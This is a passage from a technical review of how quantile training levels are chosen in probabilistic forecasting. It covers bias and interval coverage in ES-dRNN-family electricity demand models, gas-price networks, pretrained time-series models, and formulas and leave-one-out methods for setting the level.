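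Coverage in other recent measurements ranges from nearly exact to far off target. In *Pythia* (2026), the 80% intervals of two new pretrained models covered 74.5–74.8% and 70.6–72.2% of outcomes across forecast horizons. In *ISOMORPH* (2026), which uses simulated supply chains, Moirai's 80% intervals covered 93–97% of outcomes on two types of series, while those of Chronos covered 12% at most. For product demand in the same simulation, Moirai's intervals covered 80–84%, close to the target, and those of Chronos covered 63–70%.

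*Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) is the closest of these tests to demand forecasting. It covers local electricity networks four days ahead in 15-minute steps. The median coverage of the 90% intervals was 89.75% for Chronos-2 but 62.38% for its predecessor, Chronos-Bolt, whose intervals were about half as wide. Chronos-Bolt's coverage was probably low partly because its quantile levels stop at 0.1 and 0.9, so it doesn't directly predict the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles that bound a 90% interval, and partly because it reaches long horizons by treating its own median forecasts as observations.

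Chronos-2 was trained once, with the same quantile levels throughout, but the coverage of its intervals varied between datasets. Its 90% intervals covered only 77% of outcomes for daily traffic in Seattle. Its 80% intervals covered 65% of outcomes for Danish electricity, but 78.3% in *Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026). A forecaster therefore has to measure the exceedance rates on the series in question before deciding which way to move a training level, and how far.

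## Why is the central forecast sometimes trained at a level other than 0.5?

Some forecasters train the central output at a level such as 0.49 because their point forecasts are too high on average at 0.5. At 0.49, the pinball loss is 0.51 per megawatt of over-prediction and 0.49 per megawatt of under-prediction, so the forecast that minimizes the expected loss is slightly below the median. If the forecasts are too low, a level above 0.5 raises them.

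Electricity demand forecasters often measure this central bias by the mean percentage error (MPE), the average of (actual − forecast)/actual in percent. A negative MPE means over-prediction. If the errors are normally distributed, lowering the level from 0.5 to 0.49 lowers the forecast by 0.025 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 3.5% of demand, the reduction is 0.09% of demand, or 44 MW on a forecast of 50 GW.

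### The M4 competition

Slawek Smyl used the method in his winning entry to the 2018 M4 forecasting competition, which covered 100,000 series from economics, finance, industry and other fields. *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks* (Smyl, 2020) describes the model, ES-RNN, the predecessor of ES-dRNN. Both models remove the level and the seasonal pattern by exponential smoothing and forecast the logarithm of what remains.

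The competition scored point forecasts by two measures based on absolute errors, so Smyl expected the plain absolute error, equivalent to a level of 0.5, to work as the training loss. But when he withheld the last part of each series and forecast it, the forecasts tended to be too high. He therefore lowered the level by an amount that depended on the frequency of the data. The table also gives the number of series, which comes from *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies*.

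| Frequency | Series | Central training level |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 0.50 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 0.45 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 0.49 |
| Weekly | 359 | 0.47 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 0.49 |
| Hourly | 414 | 0.49 |

Smyl thought the logarithm probably caused the bias, because the network learned on a logarithmic scale while the competition measured errors on the original scale. A logarithm can bias a median forecast only if the forecast is inexact. Suppose the network's output has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale. Taking the exponential turns errors of +0.1 and −0.1 into +10.5% and −9.5%, so the forecasts are about 0.5% too high on average. This matches the direction of the observed bias, but it doesn't explain why quarterly series needed the largest correction and yearly series needed none, although both used the same logarithm.

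The bias also remained in Smyl's prediction intervals. He trained them on the interval score, which has no separate level for each bound, and outcomes exceeded the upper bound less often than they fell below the lower one. His intervals were nevertheless the most precise in the competition.

### Monthly electricity demand

*A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model* (Dudek, Pełka and Smyl, 2020) adapted the method to monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries. They chose the settings by training on data up to 2012 and forecasting 2013, and then forecast the 12 months of 2014. Their central level was 0.4, further from 0.5 than any level in Smyl's M4 entry.

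The forecasts were still too high, with an MPE of −1.11%. (The paper prints this as +1.11 because it reverses the sign.) A rough calculation suggests that training at 0.5 would have given an MPE of about −2%. The median absolute percentage error was 2.74%. If the errors were normal, half of them would lie within 0.67 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was about 4%, ignoring a few extreme errors. The 0.4 quantile lies 0.25 standard deviations below the median, or about 1% of demand.

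All 15 comparison models, including neural networks, classical statistical models and methods that average similar past years, also over-predicted, with mean percentage errors between −1.04% and −3.12%. Demand in 2014 was probably lower than earlier years suggested, and a training level can correct for this only if demand was also unexpectedly low in the validation year. A few very large errors also contributed. The median percentage error of Dudek and colleagues' model was only −0.27%, but its errors had a long tail towards over-prediction. A lower training level is a crude remedy for this, because it lowers every forecast to offset a few bad ones.

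In *3ETS+RD-LSTM*, Dudek, Pełka and Smyl then rescaled each year of demand by its own mean and spread before passing it to the network, and used exponential smoothing to forecast the next year's mean and spread. The MPE shrank from −1.11% to −0.32%, and the MAPE fell from 4.48% to 4.09%. They credit the level of 0.4 with reducing the bias, but the earlier model also used 0.4, so the improvement in MPE must have come from other changes, most likely the rescaling.

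Dudek and colleagues conclude that the new model was the only unbiased one of the 18 they compared, because a t-test did not reject an average error of zero (p = 0.44). This is weak evidence that the model is unbiased. A p-value of 0.44 for an average error of −0.32% implies a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the test would usually have missed a bias smaller than 0.8%. The true standard error is probably larger, because the test assumes that all 420 monthly errors are independent, while the 12 forecasts for each country depend on the same forecast of the yearly mean.

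### Changing only the level

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is *Recurrent Neural Networks for Forecasting Time Series with Multiple Seasonality*, in which Dudek, Smyl and Pełka compared seven versions of a network for hourly demand in the same 35 countries. The versions differed in their recurrent cells, the units that carry information from one day to the next. The researchers trained them on data from 2006–2017, tested them on 2018, and averaged five networks of each kind.

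At a level of 0.5, all seven versions over-predicted, with an MPE between −0.06% and −0.19%. For the two most accurate cell types, Dudek and colleagues then changed the level to 0.485:

| Cell type | MPE at 0.5 | MPE at 0.485 |
|---|---|---|
| dRNNCell | −0.15% | −0.04% |
| adRNNCell | −0.14% | −0.04% |

They report that accuracy did not decrease. Both results agree with a simple calculation. The median absolute percentage error for dRNNCell was 1.93%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.9% if errors are normal. Moving from the 0.5 to the 0.485 quantile then lowers the forecast by 0.11% of demand, the same as the measured change in MPE. If the forecast starts at the exact median, this shift raises the average absolute error by less than a thousandth, so the MAPE of 2.15% would change only in the third decimal place.

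Dudek and colleagues kept 0.5 for their main results to avoid over-tuning. They seem to have measured the improvement on the 2018 test data, since they compare it directly with the test results. If so, the experiment shows that changing the level shifts the bias by a predictable amount, but not that a forecaster could have known beforehand that 0.485 was right for 2018.

The comparison is also evidence that the logarithm is not the only cause of over-prediction. These networks over-predicted even though they don't take a logarithm of demand. They instead subtract the previous week's average and divide by that week's standard deviation.

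### Which error should average zero?

A perfect median forecast usually has a nonzero mean percentage error (MPE). Suppose the forecast is 100 MW and demand is equally likely to be 90 or 110 MW. The percentage errors are −11.1% and +9.1%, which average −1.0%. The MPE divides each error by actual demand, so an error of the same size in MW counts for more when demand is low.

Skewness changes the size of the effect and also separates the median from the mean. The following figures are a calculation, not a finding of the forecasting papers. Suppose that the logarithm of demand is normal with standard deviation σ, so that demand itself is slightly skewed towards high values. Let m be its median. A forecast u then has an MPE of

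1 − (u/m) · exp(σ²/2).

At σ = 0.05, the median forecast u = m has an MPE of −0.125%. To bring the MPE to zero, the forecaster has to lower u to m · exp(−σ²/2), which is the quantile at level Φ(−σ/2), or 0.49, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The mean of demand, m · exp(σ²/2), is above the median, at level Φ(σ/2), or 0.51. The MAPE also divides by actual demand, and the forecast that minimises it is at level Φ(−σ), which is lower than the level that gives zero MPE.

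| Aim of the forecast | Central level at σ = 0.05 | MPE |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest mean absolute percentage error | 0.48 | +0.125% |
| Percentage errors that average zero | 0.49 | 0 |
| Equal chances of being too high and too low | 0.50 | −0.125% |
| Errors in megawatts that average zero | 0.51 | −0.25% |

The right central level therefore depends on which error should average zero. An electricity supplier who buys the forecast amount every day may want surpluses and shortfalls to cancel over the year, which requires forecasting the mean, at a level slightly above 0.5. A researcher who wants an MPE of zero needs a level slightly below 0.5, even if the network already predicts the median perfectly.

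For national demand one day ahead, these differences are small. At σ = 0.035, an MPE of zero requires a level of 0.493 and an unbiased mean requires 0.507, and each forecast differs from the median by only about 30 MW in 50 GW. The differences matter much more for volatile series. At σ = 0.5, a perfect median has an MPE of −13%. An MPE of zero requires a level of 0.40, and an unbiased mean requires 0.60.

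These small differences are similar in size to the biases that the hourly models corrected. The percentage errors for dRNNCell had a standard deviation of 3.57%. With errors of that size, a perfect median forecast would have an MPE of about −0.06% if demand were skewed as above, and about −0.13% if it were symmetric. The measured MPE at the 0.5 level was −0.15%, so much of the apparent over-prediction may come from how the MPE is calculated.

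The share of outcomes below the central forecast would be a more direct check. If that share is close to 50%, the forecast is a correct median on average, whatever its MPE.

### From 0.49 to 0.525 for hourly demand

ES-dRNN and its two successors each use a different central level. Smyl, Dudek and Pełka (2022), in *ES-dRNN with Dynamic Attention for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, introduced ES-adRNN, which adds a cell that learns how much weight to give each input. Smyl, Dudek and Pełka (2022), in *Contextually Enhanced ES-dRNN with Dynamic Attention for Short-Term Load Forecasting*, introduced cES-adRNN. It has a second network that reads the demand of 18 countries with complete data and passes a summary to the main network. The levels for the interval bounds also differ from their targets in all three models. These are the central levels and the results for 2018:

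| Model | Training data | Central level | MPE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-dRNN, 100 networks | 2016–2017 | 0.49 | −0.20% | 2.23% |
| ES-adRNN, 5 networks | 2016–2017 | 0.485 | −0.13% | 2.20% |
| cES-adRNN, 100 networks | 2006–2017 | 0.525 | −0.25% | 1.93% |

The MPE is closer to zero for ES-adRNN than for ES-dRNN, but the lower level accounts for only about 0.04 percentage points of the difference. The rest must come from other differences between the models. Smyl and colleagues chose not to lower the level further because they thought that removing more of the bias could lead to overfitting and reduce accuracy.

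Overfitting is a reasonable concern with so little data, because the average error over one year depends partly on that year's weather and economy. If all 24 hours of a day shared the same error and different days were independent, an error with a standard deviation of 3.2% would give one country's yearly MPE a standard error of 0.17 percentage points. Averaging over 35 independent countries would reduce this to 0.03, but neighbouring countries share much of their weather, so the true figure is between 0.03 and 0.17. A bias of 0.1% in one year may therefore be largely chance, and a forecaster who removes it completely may add a similar bias to the next year's forecasts.

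A single level for all countries is also limited because it shifts each forecast in proportion to the spread of the outcomes, so it shifts forecasts more in countries and hours with volatile demand. If a network over-predicts by 0.1% everywhere, a lower level will correct the volatile series too much and the stable ones too little, even if the average MPE becomes zero.

An MPE near zero is also weak evidence of a model's quality. In Smyl and colleagues' comparison for cES-adRNN, ARIMA had an MPE of −0.01% but a MAPE of 3.30%. The standard deviation of its percentage errors was 5.3%, so a forecast with the correct mean would have had an MPE of about −0.28%. By that standard, ARIMA's forecasts were slightly too low.

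### Why did cES-adRNN over-predict at 0.525?

For cES-adRNN, Smyl and colleagues first trained the model on 2006–2015 data and validated it on 2016–2017. They adjusted the central level until the bias was close to zero, then chose the other settings by forecast error. The resulting level of 0.525 implies that the model under-predicted 2016–2017 at 0.5. They then retrained it on 2006–2017 and tested it on 2018, when it over-predicted, with an MPE of −0.25%. The MPE was the same for a single network, an average of five and an average of 100, so the networks shared this bias.

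Smyl and colleagues say they left the bias at −0.25% because reducing it may increase the forecast error, which matters more to them. This explanation doesn't fit the direction of their adjustment. A level above 0.5 raises the forecasts, so in 2018 it added to the over-prediction, and they could have reduced the bias by moving back towards 0.5. That probably wouldn't have made the forecasts less accurate. If the network's quantiles were correct, going from 0.525 to 0.5 would have lowered the average absolute error by about 0.2% of its value.

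The bias more likely changed between the two periods. Judging by the model's median absolute percentage error of 1.71%, its 0.525 quantile lies about 0.16% of demand above the median. With errors of this size, even a perfect median forecast would have had an MPE of −0.05% to −0.10%. A network that predicted the 0.525 quantile exactly in 2018 would have had an MPE between −0.21% and −0.26%, close to the measured −0.25%. The network may have learned the quantile it was trained for, while the level that suited 2016–2017 was too high for 2018. Retraining could also have contributed, since the final network had learned from two recent years that were not in the training data when Smyl and colleagues chose the level.

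## How have forecasters tuned the interval levels by hand, and did it work?

Forecasters tune the two interval levels much as they tune the central one, but they aim for the right exceedance rates instead of an average error of zero. The best-documented cases are the networks ES-dRNN, ES-adRNN and cES-adRNN. To reach a target of 90% coverage, Smyl and colleagues trained them at levels that correspond to 92.5–93% intervals, and all three networks' intervals contained slightly more than 90% of hourly demand values in 2018. But for cES-adRNN, the only one with a clearly described validation period, too many outcomes fell below the interval and too few above it.

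### The procedure

The published descriptions are short. For ES-dRNN, Smyl and colleagues write that they found the levels by experimentation, fine-tuning the percentage of exceedances. For cES-adRNN, Smyl and colleagues write that they adjusted the levels during validation and tried to get 5% of outcomes beyond each bound. They do not list the levels they tried along the way. A careful version of the procedure would be:

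1. Train the network at the target levels, 0.05 and 0.95.
2. Forecast the validation period and count the outcomes below the lower bound and above the upper bound separately.
3. If too many outcomes fall below the lower bound, reduce the lower level. If too many lie above the upper bound, raise the upper level. If there are too few, do the opposite.
4. Retrain and count again, and stop once both rates are within sampling error of 5%.
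5. Measure the rates once on test data that played no part in any of these choices.

In an example with invented numbers, errors are normally distributed, and the network puts its lower bound 10% too close to the median and its upper bound 6% too far from it.

| Round | Lower level | Upper level | Below the interval | Above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.950 | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.940 | 4.6% | 4.9% |
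| 3 | 0.033 | 0.940 | 5.0% | 4.9% |

In the first round, 7% of outcomes fall below the interval and 4% above it, against a target of 5% on each side. A forecaster who looked only at the 11% total would widen the interval on both sides and make the upper bound worse. Using the separate counts, the forecaster moves the lower level from 0.05 to 0.03 and the upper level from 0.95 to 0.94. The share below then drops by 2.4 points to 4.6%, slightly more than intended. Interpolating between the first two rounds gives a lower level of 0.033 for the third. If the sampling error is half a point, the third round is unnecessary, because 4.6% is already compatible with 5%.

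Networks trained at the same levels from different random starting weights have slightly different exceedance rates, so comparing averages over several networks is better than comparing single networks. Changing one level can also move both bounds, because they share most of the network's weights, so the forecaster has to recount the exceedances on both sides after every round, even if only one level changed.

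### Results for 2018

These are the levels and the average results across the 35 countries. The figures after the ± signs show how much the rates varied between countries.

| Model | Lower level | Upper level | Below | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | | | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| ES-dRNN | 0.035 | 0.96 | 4.88 ± 1.29% | 90.14 ± 2.43% | 4.98 ± 1.41% |
| ES-adRNN | 0.035 | 0.96 | 4.74 ± 1.47% | 90.18 ± 2.86% | 5.08 ± 1.61% |
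| cES-adRNN | 0.045 | 0.975 | 5.86 ± 1.85% | 90.51 ± 3.21% | 3.63 ± 1.47% |

If the networks had learned their quantiles perfectly and 2018 had been like the training years, the intervals would have contained 92.5% or 93% of outcomes, but they contained about 2.4 percentage points less. At each of the six bounds, the exceedance rate was 1.0 to 1.4 points higher than the training level implied. For example, the upper bound for cES-adRNN was trained at a level of 0.975, which implies that 2.5% of outcomes lie above it, but 3.6% did.

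For cES-adRNN, the error on each side is in the direction expected if the whole interval was too high. Assuming normally distributed forecast errors, the lower bound was about 0.08 standard deviations too high and the upper bound about 0.15. On average, that is around 0.3% of demand, or 150 MW for a country that uses 50 GW. The central forecast was also too high.

The direction of this error follows from the chosen levels. Smyl and colleagues deliberately used levels of 0.045 and 0.975, which imply that 4.5% of outcomes fall below the interval and 2.5% above it. They presumably chose these levels because, in 2016–2017, outcomes exceeded the upper bound more often than they fell below the lower one. In 2018, however, the network's exceedance rates were higher than the implied rates by about the same amount on both sides, so more outcomes fell below the interval than above it.

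### What would the untuned levels have given?

Smyl and colleagues did not publish exceedance rates for any of the three models at quantile levels 0.05 and 0.95, so the benefit of tuning has to be estimated. They tested ten reduced versions of ES-dRNN and four of cES-adRNN, but these versions lacked some inputs or parts of the network, or had a shorter training period, and the researchers compared only the errors of the central forecast.

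A rough estimate is possible from the results above. If errors are normal, ES-dRNN's lower bound should have been 1.81 standard deviations below the median, but the share of outcomes below it corresponds to only 1.66. The bound was therefore about 9% too close to the centre. The other five bounds were 6–8% too close. If the same percentages held at the textbook levels, the results for 2018 would have been:

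| Model | Below, at 0.05 | Inside | Above, at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ES-dRNN | 6.6% | 87.3% | 6.1% |
| ES-adRNN | 6.5% | 87.3% | 6.2% |
| cES-adRNN | 6.4% | 87.0% | 6.6% |

By this estimate, tuning improved coverage by about 3 points in every case and brought ES-dRNN and ES-adRNN close to the target exceedance rate on each side. For cES-adRNN, it reduced the error in the rate below the interval from 1.4 points to 0.9, but the rate above the interval went from 1.6 points too high to 1.4 points too low. Levels of about 0.037 and 0.964 would have given 5% on each side in 2018, close to the levels Smyl and colleagues had used for the two earlier models.

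Dudek and colleagues left the levels at 0.05 and 0.95 when they compared recurrent cells on the same 35 countries and test year, so their results partly check this estimate. Of the seven versions, one uses dRNNCell from ES-dRNN, one uses adRNNCell from the two later ES models, and the other five use standard GRU and LSTM cells or variants of them. The last column gives the interval score as a fraction of average demand.

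| Cell type | Below | Inside | Above | MAPE | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU1 | 3.19% | 92.78% | 4.03% | 2.31% | 0.152 |
| GRU2 | 4.79% | 90.40% | 4.81% | 2.26% | 0.145 |
| LSTM1 | 5.30% | 89.16% | 5.53% | 2.25% | 0.143 |
| dLSTM | 5.59% | 88.84% | 5.57% | 2.19% | 0.139 |
| LSTM2 | 5.53% | 88.52% | 5.96% | 2.16% | 0.137 |
| dRNNCell | 6.16% | 87.51% | 6.33% | 2.15% | 0.136 |
| adRNNCell | 5.68% | 88.41% | 5.91% | 2.12% | 0.133 |

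Coverage for dRNNCell was 87.5%, very close to the estimate for ES-dRNN. This supports the estimate, but the comparison is not controlled, because Dudek and colleagues' networks have no exponential smoothing, have a larger internal state and were trained on twelve years of data instead of two.

The table also shows that the right levels depend on the network. With the same levels, the exceedance rate below the interval ranged from 3.2% to 6.2%. A forecaster who took 0.035 and 0.96 from ES-dRNN and used them with GRU1 cells would have widened intervals that were already too wide. Coverage also falls as the central forecasts become more accurate, with only the last two rows out of order. The more capable cells may fit the training data more closely and so underestimate the errors on new data, but Dudek and colleagues did not test this. Whatever the cause, a forecaster who improves a network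 should check its levels again.

GRU2 had nearly the right exceedance rates without any tuning, but its interval score was 9% worse than adRNNCell's. Dudek and colleagues note that adjusting the levels could improve the intervals further. This would be a small change for a network like adRNNCell and would preserve most of its advantage in accuracy, but changing the levels cannot make GRU2's forecasts more accurate.

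The interval score for cES-adRNN was 0.123, 8% better than adRNNCell's. Smyl and colleagues print it as 0.1229%, but an interval cannot be that narrow with errors of this size, so the figure must be a fraction of demand. Tuning can explain little of the difference between the models, because with normal errors, lowering exceedance rates from 6.5% to 5% improves the expected score by about 1%. The central forecasts of cES-adRNN were also 9% more accurate, which is enough to account for its better score.

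### How far can the test results be trusted?

For cES-adRNN, Smyl and colleagues chose the interval levels on the 2016–2017 validation data, as they did the central level, which is close to the procedure above. For the two earlier models, they state only that they optimised them on data from 2016–2017. They mention a validation error but do not say which days it came from. With only two years of data, holding out one year would have left a single winter per country for training.

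The results for the two earlier models are suspiciously good. All four exceedance rates are within 0.3 points of 5%. Even if the 35 countries were independent, the average rate for a year would have a sampling error of 0.1–0.2 points, and the true error is larger because countries share weather. So close a match would also require the levels to suit 2018 as well as they suited earlier years. The rates for cES-adRNN, which had a separate validation period, missed by 0.9 and 1.4 points. Smyl and colleagues may have adjusted the earlier levels after seeing results for 2018, though they do not say so, and the close match could also be luck. Either way, the cES-adRNN result is better evidence of how well levels tuned on earlier years carry over to a new one.

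All the models, including those of Dudek and colleagues, were tested on the same year, 2018, so their results do not confirm each other independently. If that year had unusually calm weather, all their intervals would have looked better than they would in a typical year. A test on several years, with the levels chosen anew for each year from earlier data, would show how much the exceedance rates vary.

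It is also unclear whether Smyl and colleagues tuned the levels on single networks or on averages of networks, and the two need slightly different levels. The published rates for ES-dRNN come from an average of 100 networks, and those for ES-adRNN come from an average of five.

In *Context Neural Networks*, Sriramulu, Bergmeir and Smyl (2024) used a similar loss in a later model but trained only the central output, at a quantile level of 0.48, so their results do not help answer these questions.

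### One pair of levels for 35 countries

An average exceedance rate of 5% is of limited use to a grid operator in a country where the rate is 8%. The standard deviation between countries was 1.3–1.9 percentage points on each side of the interval. If the rates for cES-adRNN are roughly normally distributed, about four of the 35 countries had more than 8% of outcomes below the interval.

Some of this variation is chance. For one country and one year, the sampling error is 0.65 points if the exceedances of any two hours of the same day have a correlation of 0.3. It is about 1.2 points if a year of demand holds as much information as 330 independent hours, as Zhai and colleagues' results for New England suggest. After allowing for this error, the real differences between countries have a standard deviation of 0.5–1.1 points for ES-dRNN's lower bound and 1.4–1.7 points for cES-adRNN's.

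The published figures also indicate what kind of difference this is. The share inside the interval is 100% minus the shares below and above it. If the two exceedance rates varied independently between countries, the coverage of ES-dRNN would have a standard deviation of

√(1.29² + 1.41²) = 1.91 points.

The actual figure is 2.43, so the two rates must tend to rise and fall together. The implied correlation is 0.62 for ES-dRNN, 0.72 for ES-adRNN and 0.87 for cES-adRNN. Countries with too many outcomes below the interval usually also had too many above it, so the problem was more that the intervals were too narrow in some countries and too wide in others than that they were too high or too low.

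A single pair of levels cannot correct this, because lowering the lower level moves the lower bound outwards everywhere. A forecaster could give each country its own levels in the loss, provided the network's inputs identify the country. That would mean tuning 70 levels, each on one country's validation data. With a year of data per country, the random error in each measured rate could be as large as the difference to be corrected. Adjusting each country's levels for only part of its measured deviation would be safer. If the real differences between countries have a standard deviation of 1.1 points and the sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.65, about three quarters of a country's measured deviation is real on average. If those standard deviations are 0.5 and 1.2, only about 15% is real.

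The same problem can arise between hours or seasons. Smyl and colleagues broke down the errors of ES-dRNN's central forecasts by hour, weekday and month, but did not break down its exceedance rates this way.

### Searching for the levels in gas-price networks

In their work on Dutch natural gas prices, Schlueter and colleagues tuned the quantile levels along with other settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers. They searched from 0.01 to 0.15 for the lower level and from 0.8 to 0.99 for the upper level, first trying random combinations of settings and then fine-tuning by hand. They explain that reaching the 95% quantile might require training at 98%. They do not report the levels they chose, so readers cannot tell how far these were from 0.05 and 0.95.

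They held out the last tenth of the data before the test period for validation, which was about 270 trading days for the first test. A correct 5% bound should have 13 or 14 exceedances over those days, and the sampling error of its exceedance rate is 1.3 percentage points even if the days are independent. That is enough data to rule out the extreme levels in the search range, but hardly enough to distinguish 0.035 from 0.05.

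To choose between levels, an automatic search also has to compare the networks' exceedance rates or their losses at the target levels. Comparing each network's loss at its own training levels would nearly always lead to choosing 0.01 and 0.99, because the pinball loss gets smaller towards the extremes. For a perfect forecast of a standard normal outcome, the expected loss is 0.103 at level 0.05 and 0.027 at level 0.01. Schlueter and colleagues do not say which measure they used.

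Their tests cover 165 days from June 2021 to January 2022, when prices rose sharply, and 60 days from October 2022 to January 2023. The target coverage was 90%. For comparison, they trained two of the networks with a different loss, which takes the average width of the intervals that contain the outcome and adds a penalty if coverage is below the target. They also fitted a statistical model with changing volatility.

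| Method | Coverage, 2021–2022 | Coverage, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, searched levels | 83.6% | 88.5% |
| Convolutional network, searched levels | 63.0% | 89.5% |
| LSTM, searched levels | 27.4% | 89.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron, coverage penalty | 90.7% | 97.8% |
| Convolutional network, coverage penalty | 88.2% | 85.8% |
| Statistical model | 83.6% | 88.3% |

Searching for the levels did not protect the networks from the price shock. The standard deviation of daily price changes was 0.45 before July 2021 and 11.54 afterwards, and no training level chosen beforehand could have allowed for such a change. Even if the spread of errors had only doubled, a lower bound would have needed a training level of about 0.0005 for 5% of outcomes to fall below it, and a network cannot learn that quantile from a few thousand prices.

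In the second period, all three networks with searched levels came within 2 points of the target. Coverage measured over only 60 days has a sampling error of almost 4 points, so this is weak evidence that the levels were right. The statistical model did equally well, and by then the networks had also been trained on the volatile prices. The coverage penalty worked better during the shock, but afterwards the perceptron trained with it produced intervals almost twice as wide as those of the perceptron with searched levels.

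### Is tuning by hand worth it?

Every change of level requires retraining, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. ES-dRNN is small, with about 229,000 parameters, and Smyl and colleagues could train it in less than an hour on a desktop computer without a graphics processor. Three rounds with five networks each would take at most 15 hours on one such machine, and less if several networks train at once. The final average may contain 100 networks, but the tuning can use fewer. If each network's bound has an independent random error of 0.3 standard deviations, averaging 100 networks instead of five only reduces the exceedance rate from 5.2% to 5.0%. Smyl and colleagues expect the model to need retraining only about twice a year. Retraining is a much more serious obstacle for someone using a large pretrained model with fixed quantile outputs.

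A second concern is that the levels may overfit the validation period, which is why Smyl and colleagues avoided extensive tuning. Two levels cannot overfit in the way that thousands of weights can, but they can still fit the random error of a particular year. Suppose the untuned exceedance rate is wrong by b points on average, and each year's rate also has an independent random error with standard deviation s. Without tuning, the mean squared error in the test year is b² + s². Tuning until the validation rate is exactly 5% removes the systematic error but adds the validation year's random error to the test year's, so the mean squared error becomes 2s². Tuning therefore helps only if b is larger than s.

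For the three demand models, b was probably between 1.1 and 1.6 points. Unless the countries' errors are strongly correlated, this is well above the sampling error of an average over many countries, so tuning a common pair of levels was probably worthwhile. For a single country with one validation year, s could be as high as 1.2, and the benefit would be small or uncertain. A longer validation period helps because two years of data reduce the random error from tuning to s²/2. This assumes that the systematic error stays the same between periods, which was apparently not true of cES-adRNN.

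A network trained at 0.035 no longer minimises the pinball loss at level 0.05, by which others will judge its 5% bound. That is a good reason not to tune if the untuned network has the right exceedance rate on new data, but when the rate is wrong, correcting it usually improves the score at the target level too. If 6.5% of new outcomes fall below the bound, moving it down reduces the expected loss at level 0.05, and the best shift of equal size in every hour brings the rate to exactly 5%. Changing the training level moves the bound further in volatile hours than in calm ones, but for a small change the effect is similar. The mismatch therefore does harm mainly when the validation period is misleading. For cES-adRNN, 3.6% of outcomes lay above the upper bound in 2018, so a slightly lower upper level would have improved both the exceedance rate and the score.

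## Can the right training level be calculated instead of found by trial?

The right training level can largely be calculated for a linear model fitted to independent observations. A short formula gives a rough level, and a search devised by Gibbs and colleagues finds a better one in a few fits. Neither method works unchanged for a neural forecaster, because nobody knows how many of a network's weights to count and because demand in neighbouring hours is not independent. Parts of both methods are still useful there.

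### A formula for the level

The under-coverage theorem of Bai and colleagues puts the coverage of a model trained at level q at about q − (q − ½)κ, where κ = d/n is the number of inputs per observation. A forecaster who wants coverage τ can set this expression equal to τ and solve for q:

q = (τ − κ/2)/(1 − κ).

With τ = 0.9 and ten observations per input, the training level is 0.85/0.9, or 0.944. Gibbs and colleagues print the denominator as 1 − κ/2 in the November 2025 version of their paper. This must be a misprint, because it would give a training level of 0.895, and the training level has to be above the target of 0.9.

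An equivalent form is easier to read:

q − ½ = (τ − ½)/(1 − κ).

For both upper and lower quantiles, the training level has to be 1/(1 − κ) times as far from 0.5 as the target is. With 50 observations per input, a target of 0.95 needs a level of 0.959, and a target of 0.05 needs 0.041. With ten observations per input, the formula gives a level of exactly 0 for a target of 0.05, and no forecaster can train a 0 quantile for an outcome that has no lower limit.

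The theorem is an approximation for small κ, and it becomes less accurate as the level approaches 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues also give a set of equations that hold for larger κ. For normally distributed noise and ten observations per input, these equations give a coverage of 85.7% for a model trained at 0.9 and 89.2% for one trained at 0.944, the level given by the formula. The formula therefore corrects most of the error, but reaching 90% requires a level of about 0.956.

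Real data can depart much further from the theory, as the medical data with five observations per input did. The table also includes Bai and colleagues' results for other subsets of the same data. Its last column gives the level calculated from the formula for 90% coverage.

| Observations per input | Coverage by the formula | Measured coverage | Recommended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.6% | 89.8% | 0.904 |
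| 20 | 88.0% | 89.5% | 0.921 |
| 10 | 86.0% | 88.7% | 0.944 |
| 5 | 82.0% | 87.2% | 1.000 |
| 2 | 70.0% | 84.8% | none |

With ten observations per input, the model missed its target by 1.3 percentage points, not 4. If the shortfall remains the same fraction of q − ½, training at 0.944 would give about 93% coverage, so the correction would more than double the size of the error. A forecaster with real data needs to measure the coverage instead of calculating it from the number of inputs.

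### Leaving out one observation at a time

Since coverage on the training points always stays close to the training level, Gibbs and colleagues use leave-one-out coverage instead. They remove each observation in turn, fit the model to the others, and record whether the removed outcome lies at or below the fitted quantile. Leave-one-out coverage is the share of removed outcomes that do. This tests each model on an outcome that was not used to fit it, while leaving only one observation out of each fit.

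They then choose the training level at which the leave-one-out coverage equals the target. In their experiments this coverage never fell as the level rose, so they could use binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle of the range and keeps the half that must contain the answer. Seven steps shrink a starting range of 0.9 to 1 to a width of less than 0.001.

Refitting the model without each observation in turn would be slow, since seven steps with 300 observations would take 2,100 fits. Gibbs and colleagues found a way to get all 300 leave-one-out results from a single fit, which reduces the total to seven.

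The shortcut uses dual variables, which a linear-programming solver produces along with the coefficients. Each observation has one. At training level q, it equals

- q if the outcome lies above the fitted quantile,
- −(1 − q) if the outcome lies below it,
- some number between these two if the outcome lies exactly on it.

An observation's dual variable can be thought of as its pull on the fit, upward if positive and downward if negative. At the minimum the pulls balance, so they sum to zero, both on their own and when multiplied by the values of any input. These conditions determine the dual variables of the points on the fitted line or plane.

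For example, with the ten demand values from the first section (41, 44, 46, 47, 49, 50, 52, 53, 56 and 62 GW), the best single forecast at q = 0.25 is 46. The seven values above it each have a dual variable of 0.25, for a total of 1.75, and the two below it each have −0.75, for a total of −1.5. The dual variables must sum to zero, so the one for 46 itself is −0.25.

Gibbs and colleagues proved that an observation with a negative dual variable lies below the quantile fitted without it, and one with a positive dual variable lies above. Here three of the ten observations, 41, 44 and 46, have negative dual variables, so the leave-one-out coverage is 30%, calculated without any refitting. The theorem can be checked on two of the values. Without 46, the 0.25 quantile of the remaining nine values is 47, and 46 lies below it. Without 47, the quantile is 46, and 47 lies above it.

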